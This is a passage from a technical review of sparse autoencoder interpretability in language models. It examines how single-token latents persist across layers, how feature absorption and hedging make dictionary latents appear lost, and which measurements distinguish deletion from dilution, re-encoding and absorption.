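Single-token latents survive this step better than others. Cho and colleagues measured how similar each latent was to its match in layer 1, relative to the similarity of random vectors. Single-token latents averaged 10.7 standard deviations above the random level, and other latents averaged 4.0. Single-token latents also changed direction less between layers 1 and 2. If the first layer mainly removed token identity, single-token latents should have survived less well than others.

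### Why a falling count does not mean forgetting

The number of single-token latents found depends on the rules for finding them. When Cho and colleagues dropped the requirement for a complete word, the number in GPT-2 Small rose from 364 to 4,227. The rules also miss latents that clearly track a token. The most similar pairs of latents in layers 5 and 6 were overwhelmingly for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", but only two latents in each layer passed all three rules.

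The count also depends on dictionary size. As dictionaries for GPT-2 Small grew from 4 to 32 times the width of the stream, the number of single-token latents rose from about 25 to 364. A dictionary has a limited number of latents and learns the ones that most reduce its reconstruction error. In later layers, it has to reconstruct much more than the token. If dilution shrinks a token's vector to a fifth of the stream's length, the vector accounts for only about 4 percent of the squared length, so a latent devoted to it reduces the error less. The number of token latents can therefore fall even if every token's vector remains in the stream. Token probes avoid this problem because they read the stream directly.

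For most of the other models, Cho and colleagues report counts from a second method, which uses only weights. It compares each latent's decoder direction with every token's embedding and selects the latent if the highest cosine similarity is above 0.2 and its lead over the second-highest is among the largest 1 percent in that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, this method found 2,626 single-token latents across 26 layers, only 3 percent of them in layer 0.

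That looks very different from GPT-2 Small, but the method cannot select more than 1 percent of the latents in any layer. For Gemma-2-2B, the limit is about 164 latents, and layers 1 and 2 are close to it, at 156 and 157. The counts are more informative where they fall well below the limit. In Gemma-2-2B, they drop to 51 in layer 19 and rise to 101 in the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fall from 328 in layer 1 to 1 in the last layer.

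In Gemma-2-2B's last layers, the method may be finding latents for the next token instead of the current one, so the late rise in the count probably has little to do with information kept from the input. Gemma models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a latent that helps predict "Manhattan" also points along the embedding of "Manhattan". Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and its count does not recover.

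### Removing token latents at different depths

Cho and colleagues then tested whether these latents affect the output. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its activation times its decoder direction from the stream, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the logit of the latent's token. They compared this change with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the others in 178 of 208 layers.

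In the smaller Gemma models, the effect grew with depth. The table gives the average change in the logit for two families of dictionaries, Gemma Scope and a set that uses a different activation function, BatchTopK.

| Model and dictionary | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
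| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |

Removing early latents disrupted the token's logit-lens readings in later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late ones. Part of that difference arises because a layer in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

Erasure would produce small effects in early layers, but so would dilution and self-repair, and the large effects in late layers may come from latents that represent predictions. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow this pattern. Its largest drop, 1.83, is in layer 1, and its drop in the second-to-last layer is only 0.11.

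The choice of logit also limits what these ablations show about memory. If a latent responds to "Manhattan" as the current token, ablating the latent makes the model less likely to write "Manhattan" again. That does not show whether the model still depends on the current token to predict a different word.

Some of the effect also comes from the direction itself. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues removed other latents whose directions were as close as possible to the same tokens' embeddings. Removing them lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for removing the single-token latents.

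### A 46-fold gap between dictionaries

Single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B when measured by the first method. Taken at face value, this would suggest that Llama keeps far less information about individual tokens.

The gap between Gemma-2-9B and Llama is based on very few latents. Cho and colleagues divide the total count for a model by the number of latents in one layer. For Gemma-2-9B, the result is 0.14 percent of 16,384, or about 23 latents. Llama's share is 46 times smaller, or about one latent out of the 32,768 in a layer, so finding a second one would have halved the gap.

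The comparison also changes the language model, its tokenizer, the training data, and the dictionary's width and training method. The Llama dictionaries, known as LlamaScope, were trained with an activation function called TopK, which keeps only the strongest latents at each token, and then converted to another called JumpReLU, which keeps every latent above a threshold. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-absence of single-token latents to this conversion, because it changes the distribution of activations on which the first method relies. In LlamaScope, the gap between the two strongest activations never exceeded 0.17, below the required 0.3.

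The second method, which ignores activations, finds 2,872 single-token latents in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,759 in Gemma-2-9B. As shares of all latents, these counts differ by a factor of about two. Each of the 2,872 Llama latents was active on its token at least once in the test text.

Measured effects also vary between dictionaries trained on the same model. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. In layer 1, allowing a TopK dictionary 100 active latents per token instead of 25 reduced the average effect of removing a token latent from 0.152 to 0.036. Each comparison used the same language model, so these differences can't come from what the model keeps or deletes. Cho and colleagues found that the activation function alone did not explain the differences between dictionary families, so other details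 of training may be responsible.

LlamaScope latents also seem to be more redundant than Gemma Scope latents. Removing one single-token latent worsened the token's logit lens rank at the same layer by no more than a factor of about two in 96 to 98 percent of cases for LlamaScope, compared with 62 to 71 percent for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma-2 models. If several latents represent the same token, one of them can drop out in the next layer without any loss of information.

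### Links that decoder cosine misses

A latent may also influence latents in the next layer that point in quite different directions. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for such links in the small model Pythia-160M. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream before and after layer 8 and on the output of that layer's MLP block. They searched for triples in which a latent $s$ from the stream before the layer and a latent $u$ from the MLP output together predict a latent $t$ in the stream after the layer.

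The first step was to find out which target latents the MLP block changes. If $r$ is the stream after the layer, $m$ is the MLP output and $E$ is the encoder of the dictionary for the new stream, the change is

$$\Delta z = E(r) - E(r - m).$$

The same dictionary encodes the stream with and without the MLP output, so this step requires no matching between dictionaries. Droste and colleagues then scored each triple by

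$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{sd}(z_t)},$$

where $z_t$ is the target's activation and $\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s, u]$ is its average on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active. The score is high when the two latents together predict more activation than their separate effects would add up to.

Finally, they tested the triples by ablation. On tokens where both $s$ and $u$ were active, they subtracted the contribution of $u$ from the MLP output and encoded the resulting stream again. They counted a transition as strong if the target's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. They ran a similar test on Gemma-3-4B, but only for the highest-scoring triples. The table shows how many strong transitions a decoder cosine threshold would miss because neither $s$ nor $u$ is similar enough to $t$.

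| | Pythia-160M, layer 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 of 231,198 |
| Strong transitions | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Missed at a cosine of 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Missed at a cosine of 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

A high cosine is still informative, although a low one does not rule out a causal link. In Pythia-160M, 70 percent of the triples with a cosine of at least 0.7 between $u$ and $t$ were strong, compared with 14.5 percent of all triples.

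In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues removed the old latent $s$ instead and measured the effect on $u$. The effect was strong in 92 percent of 4,096 highly ranked pairs. So the MLP block often uses a latent from the old stream to write in a different direction.

The 88.0 percent figure applies to transitions, and one target can appear in many triples, so it does not mean that 88 percent of latents lack a match. A causal link between two latents also doesn't make them the same feature. If a latent for "Barack" helps to activate one for "Obama", the model has used the first feature but may not have kept it.

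Droste and colleagues count a transition as strong whether the MLP latent raises or lowers the target's activation. The sign of this effect is crucial for erasure, because an MLP latent that exactly cancels a target has a cosine of −1 with it, and a search for high cosines would miss it.

Encoding the residual stream with and without the MLP output could help find features that the MLP block cancels. If a latent is active without the MLP output and inactive with it, the MLP block has switched it off. But the block may not have cancelled the feature, because the Pythia dictionaries allow only 100 active latents per token. If the MLP output strengthens other latents, it can push a weak one out of the top 100 without subtracting anything from it.

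### What an unmatched latent can show

The table below lists six things that can happen to a latent's vector in the next layer. "Joined" means the layer adds a perpendicular vector four times as long whenever the feature is present, and the next dictionary represents the two vectors together. A decoder match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, and a co-activation match requires at least 0.95.

| What happens to the vector | Decoder match | Co-activation match | Projection ratio |
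|---|---|---|---|
| Erased without a trace | No | No | 0 |
| Moved to a perpendicular direction | No | Yes | 0 |
| Kept and joined by a longer vector | No | Yes | 1 |
| Kept, but split evenly between two latents | Yes | No | 1 |
| Kept, split evenly and joined by a longer vector | No | No | 1 |
| Reduced by 80 percent on every token | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |

A latent that fails only one test may only have changed direction or split. Failing both tests is better evidence that something has happened to the feature, but the first and fifth rows show that the vector could have vanished or be fully intact. A latent can also lack a match because other latents have absorbed it, and checking for this requires separate tests.

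Comparing the projection ratio of the latent's contribution with that of a random vector distinguishes the first row from the fifth without a second dictionary. Unmatched latents are useful mainly as candidates for this test.

The list will also omit some cases of erasure. In the last row, a layer removes most of the feature, but the next dictionary can still learn a latent with the same direction and proportional activations. Both measures ignore scale, so the two latents can match perfectly despite the loss.

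## How to tell deletion from absorption into other dictionary features

In absorption, a latent stops activating even though its feature remains in the residual stream at full strength, because more specific latents carry the feature's direction instead. Absorption results from how researchers train the dictionary and involves no change in the language model, whereas deletion removes a vector from the stream. Measurements on the stream can distinguish the two, but each measurement can give a wrong answer, so a convincing case for deletion needs several.

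### Why "starts with S" goes silent on "short"

*A is for Absorption* studies latents for first letters, mostly in Gemma-2-2B, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S tokens it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. But it is not active on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S in the residual stream. Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", is active there instead.

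The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". When the researchers first removed the probe direction from the latent's contribution, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the latent's first-letter component, not on whatever else the latent represents.

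This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $f_1$ the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for what is specific to "short". The stream contains $f_1$ for other S words and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short". Suppose two latents have the following weights, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption).

| Latent | Encoder reads | Decoder writes |
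|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On "short", the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The sum of the activations is $2 - \delta$. If "short" has probability $p_{11}$ and other S words have probability $p_{10}$, the average penalty is proportional to

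$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the S latent is completely silent on "short".

In the calculation, the "short" latent writes a longer vector as $\delta$ grows. Many training methods keep every decoder direction at length 1, so the latent would need an activation of 1.41 to write the same vector. The sum of activations would still fall from 2 to 1.41. TopK dictionaries have no explicit sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active at once, and absorption frees a place for another latent. Absorption also occurred in a toy TopK dictionary.

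Real features vary in strength and do not always form a strict hierarchy. Absorption is often partial under these conditions, so a weakly active latent does not prove that the feature itself has weakened. In another toy experiment, the general feature varied in strength, and its latent had an activation of 0.22 when the general and specific features both had strength 1. The latent did not activate when the general feature dropped to 0.75. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent's activation stayed at 0.67 on inputs with both.

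### Measuring absorption

The original measure in *A is for Absorption* works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the stream for each first letter, and find the main latents that best identify that letter.
2. Collect the words on which the probe is right but all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much ablating each latent lowers the logit of the right letter, relative to the average of the wrong ones.
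4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words on which the probe is right. Every dictionary tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and had no obvious trend across layers.

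This measure probably undercounts, since it misses cases where several latents share the direction or the main latent stays weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating anything at the word has little effect. The letter can still be in the stream at the word, so a failed ablation doesn't show that it was deleted.

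A variant avoids the ablation by asking what share of the probe's reading a latent supplies. For a stream $h$, a probe direction $p$, and a latent with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $w_i$, the share is

$$\frac{z_i\,(w_i \cdot p)}{h \cdot p}.$$

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that works at every layer and covers partial absorption and absorption by several latents. It is part of *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for dictionaries. In a test of this kind, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts absorption as full when the main latents are practically zero and one other latent supplies at least 40 percent of the reading, with a cosine of at least 0.025. A separate score for partial absorption counts up to three latents with cosines of at least 0.1. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of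 concepts.

### From one layer's dictionary to the next

The "starts with S" latent in layer 3's dictionary may be active on "short" while the one in layer 4's dictionary is inactive, even if the model has not changed the feature between those layers. *A is for Absorption* found that dictionaries vary widely in which letters they absorb, so the dictionaries of two neighbouring layers can easily differ.

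A small amount of absorption can make a surviving latent appear lost. To meet a co-activation threshold of 0.95, a successor must have at least 90 percent of the original latent's squared activation, so a latent for words starting with S could miss the threshold if the dictionary absorbed slightly more than one in ten of those words into other latents.

Decoder matching would still pair the two latents, because absorption changes which inputs activate the general latent but not the direction it writes. If the next dictionary divides all S words among specific latents, it has no general latent to match, and the feature appears lost under both methods. These studies of absorption examine one dictionary at a time, so they do not show how many latents drop out between layers for this reason.

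### Narrow dictionaries, nested dictionaries and atomic features

Making a dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but a dictionary with no room for a feature mixes part of it into latents for correlated features, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging*. They trained a single latent on two features, where the second appeared only with the first, and only 20 percent of the time. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. This happens because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower average squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of the second.

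Hedging can make a surviving feature look partly deleted. Suppose a researcher tracks the direction $f_1 + 0.25 f_2$, believing it represents only $f_1$, on an input where both features have strength 1. If a later layer deletes $f_2$, the reading falls by 20 percent even though $f_1$ has not changed.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. They measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along random directions. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took its direction mainly from a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to those files. Hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero with 65,536.

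Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training several dictionaries nested inside one another. In the main version from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the stream on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the small dictionary has no specific latent for a special case, its reconstruction gets worse when the general latent fails to fire on that case.

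Ordinary dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories illustrate absorption. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary kept both the general latent and the specific one.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary explained 70 percent of the variance in the stream, and the BatchTopK dictionary explained 72 percent. Both dictionaries decompose activations from the same layer, so the training method alone can determine whether first-letter latents seem to fail on about half of their words.

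Matryoshka dictionaries only partly solve absorption. Their inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training, which improved several scores but did not eliminate absorption or hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee the same latents across runs or sparsity levels.

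Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, and dictionaries recover the most common features first and rarer ones as they grow. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents.

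Their results for the prefix "a" look much like absorption. In a dictionary with 512 latents, the general "a" latent was active on 96 percent of inputs with the prefix "ab". With 2,048 latents, the general latent was active on 24 percent of those inputs, and a separate "ab" latent had a direction that combined 0.85 of the "ab" direction with 0.36 of the "a" direction. Much larger dictionaries again had a good general latent.

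The larger dictionaries also had more active latents per input, with 128 in the largest and 32 in the small ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries the same number, the general latent no longer disappeared at medium sizes. Having too few active latents may be a bigger cause of the disappearance than dictionary size. However, their results come from finished text embeddings, not from successive layers of a residual stream.

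### The reconstruction error

A feature that no latent carries can still be in the dictionary's error term, $e = h - \hat{h}$. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 along the feature's direction. The reading along $d$ is then exactly

$$h \cdot d = b_{\text{dec}} \cdot d + \sum_i z_i\,(w_i \cdot d) + e \cdot d.$$

The first term is the same for every input, so any difference in the stream along $d$ between two inputs must appear in the latents or the error.

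Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted linear maps from the stream to the error for many dictionaries. The maps explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, so the error is not just noise. Engels et al. also showed that the error was not predictable mainly because dictionaries underestimate how active their latents should be. They found that the maps explained less of the error in wider dictionaries, which fits their view that part of the error consists of features the dictionary has not yet learned.

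The tokens that larger dictionaries reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller dictionaries did, so a bigger dictionary may not recover a particular missing feature. Engels and colleagues also used the output of an earlier layer's dictionary to reduce the part of the error that the linear map did not explain. So an earlier dictionary can capture information that a later one misses, even though the later stream still contains it.

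### Tracking a fixed direction

The test that needs the least compute starts from the vector $v$ that an early component wrote. A researcher sets $d = v / \lVert v \rVert$ and, at every later layer, records the raw reading $h \cdot d$ and the normalized reading $(h \cdot d)/\lVert h \rVert$, where $h$ is the residual stream vector at that layer. Dilution lowers only the normalized reading.

This test can't distinguish deletion from re-encoding, because both remove the feature from its old direction. It can also miss deletion if a later component writes something else along $d$. Using a latent's decoder direction instead of $v$ adds the risk of hedging.

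Features in a hierarchy are also harder to track. Peng and colleagues show that if a general feature is active whenever a specific one is, part of the general direction can move between the two without changing the reconstruction or which inputs activate either feature. The specific feature then has no unique direction. It helps to follow the general feature on inputs where the specific one is absent.

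The control is a random vector of the same length. A stricter control is a random vector with the same statistical spread as the writing layer's outputs. A loss counts as selective only if it is larger than the control's loss.

### Retraining a probe at each layer

If the old direction fades, a new probe trained on the later stream can show whether the information has moved. The test words should not appear in the probe's training data. Otherwise a probe for "starts with S" could succeed by recognizing "short" and "storm" individually, even if nothing in the stream marked the letter they share.

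As with token identity, a probe may succeed by using other clues, or fail because it has too little training data or because the feature is encoded nonlinearly. Training the same kind of probe on the same number of examples at an earlier layer, where the feature is certainly present, helps rule out a lack of data if that probe succeeds.

### Searching the active latents for the missing direction

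When the raw reading is intact but the expected latent is inactive, a researcher can rank all the active latents by $z_i (w_i \cdot d)$. If the feature was absorbed, one or a few latents should supply most of the reading, and they should respond to special cases of the feature, such as one particular word that starts with S. If no latents supply the reading, it must come from the error term.

Finding some contribution proves little, because the terms have to add up to the reading. A low cosine threshold is also a weak filter. Gemma-2-2B's stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Roughly one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025, while 0.1 is nearly five standard deviations from zero. A latent that just passes the lower threshold needs other evidence, such as a large share of the reading or an effect on the model's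 answer.

Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents provides a control. If a shuffled dictionary produces equally large contributions along $d$, the supposed absorber may have been identified by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a shuffled dictionary, among other damaged ones, to check whether quality scores measured anything real. The causal check used for "short" is better. There, removing only the letter component from the latent's contribution eliminated its effect.

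### Ablating the feature at its source

The next test is to remove $v$ right after the early component writes it, rerun the model, and encode the later stream with the later dictionary. If the reading along $d$ at the later layer barely changes, the intact model had probably erased $v$ by then. If the reading drops by about the length of $v$, then $v$ normally survives to that layer.

The latents that change show what the feature influences, including links that cosine matching misses, but they don't necessarily represent the feature itself.

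This test can miss absorption. In the two-latent model with $\delta = 1$, removing $f_1$ from the stream on "short" leaves $f_2$. The "short" latent reads only $f_2$, so its activation stays at 1, and the S latent stays at 0. The dictionary still reconstructs $f_1 + f_2$, with the "short" latent supplying $f_1$, and the error becomes $-f_1$. The test should therefore include the error and the raw reading as well as the latents.

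Droste and colleagues counted a change in a latent as meaningful if it exceeded two standard deviations, but this threshold can be too low for latents that are rarely active. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength, its standard deviation is about 3 percent of that strength, so a 6 percent change would count. Ablating random vectors of the same length shows how many latents pass the threshold for unrelated reasons, such as competition for places in a TopK dictionary.

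### Blocking the suspected eraser

If a particular component seems to remove the feature, the researcher can hide $v$ from that component alone, as Janiak and colleagues did in GELU-4L. The raw reading should recover if the component was deleting the feature, but stay the same if other dictionary features absorbed it, because then no component removed anything.

Blocking the path can give the same result for re-encoding as for deletion, because a component that moves a feature to a new direction also cancels the old one. If the feature was re-encoded, blocking the path should also make its new form disappear, so the researcher has to check for that. Ordinary damping can give the same result too, so the researcher should repeat the test on the same component with a random vector.

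A negative result can be misleading if several components remove the feature, because the others may remove what the blocked one leaves. Blocking also changes the scale of the input. If $v$ has length 5, is perpendicular to everything else, and the whole stream has length 20, removing $v$ shortens the stream to 19.4. Normalization then makes everything else about 3 percent larger. Keeping the original normalization scale during the test avoids this.

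### Restoring the direction later

The last intervention adds the missing part of $v$ back after the eraser and measures the effect on the model's predictions. This tests whether the deletion matters, but not whether it happened. If predictions get worse, clearing the feature may have been useful. If the model regains an ability, the deletion removed something it could still have used. If predictions don't change, that suggests later layers ignore the feature, but attention may already have copied the information elsewhere, as it does with first letters in Gemma-2-2B.

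Predictions can also get worse simply because the altered stream is unlike anything the later layers received in training, so the choice of control vector matters. According to Engels and colleagues, earlier researchers found that replacing the stream with an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. Later work found no such gap when the comparison vector pointed along the difference between two real activations. Restoration experiments should include both random vectors and differences between real activations as controls.

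### Repeating the tests with other dictionaries

Every test that uses a dictionary should be repeated with dictionaries trained at the same layer but with different random seeds, widths and numbers of active latents. If the missing latent reappears in one of these dictionaries, its absence reflected the original dictionary more than the model.

Chanin showed how much the random seed can matter by training four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured plain reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. Chanin did not test the absorption score, so how noisy that score is remains unclear.

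Agreement between dictionaries is weaker evidence than disagreement. Sparsity pushes every ordinary dictionary towards absorption, so the feature's latent may fail to fire on the same word in all of them. Even if the latent is missing under every seed and width, the feature could still be in the stream, and only the raw reading can rule that out.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an early component writes a feature of size 5 into a residual stream of length 20. By a later layer, the feature's latent is inactive. The table shows four possible explanations.

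| Explanation | Raw reading | Stream length | Normalized reading | Raw reading with the suspect blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 5 | 80 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 20 | 0.015 | 4.8 |
| Re-encoding | 0.3 | 20 | 0.015 | 4.8 |
| Absorption | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |

Under dilution, the feature is still 5 units long, but its share of the stream's squared length has fallen from 6 to 0.4 percent. The later dictionary may therefore have no latent for it, in which case the feature ends up in the error term.

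Under deletion, 4.7 of the 5 units are gone, and blocking the suspected eraser restores 4.5 of them, or 96 percent of the loss. As a control, the researcher adds a random vector of size 5 at the same point. If that vector shrinks only to 4, general damping explains about 1 unit of the loss, and the remaining 3.7 are specific to the feature.

Re-encoding a feature gives the same four measurements as deleting it. Only a new probe distinguishes the two. It finds 5 units along a perpendicular direction, and this falls to 0.2 when the suspected component is blocked, so the component was moving the feature, not just removing it.

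Under absorption, the feature's own latent has an activation of 0, but another latent has an activation of 10 and a decoder cosine of 0.5 with the feature's direction. This second latent contributes $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ units along that direction, which is the whole reading. It also contributes 8.7 units in a perpendicular direction, so someone looking at its strongest examples would probably label it "short" and not notice the S.

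### Decision table

Several of these can happen to one feature at once. For example, a layer may delete half of it while the next dictionary absorbs the rest, so the sizes of the readings matter as well as their direction. "Random" refers to a random vector of the same length added at the same layer.

| Conclusion | Raw reading along the old direction | Normalized reading | New probe | What supplies the old direction in the dictionary | Blocking the suspect |
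|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Falls much more than random | Falls | Fails, unless other clues remain | Almost nothing | Restores the reading |
| General damping | Falls about as much as random | Falls | Usually succeeds | Any latents, more weakly | Restores the feature and random alike |
| Dilution | Steady | Falls as the stream grows | Usually succeeds | Its own latent, other latents or the error | No effect |
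| Re-encoding | Falls much more than random | Falls | Succeeds in a new direction | Almost nothing | Restores the old form and weakens the new one |
| Absorption | Steady | Steady | Succeeds | More specific latents | No effect |
| Missed by the dictionary | Steady | Steady | Succeeds | The error | No effect |
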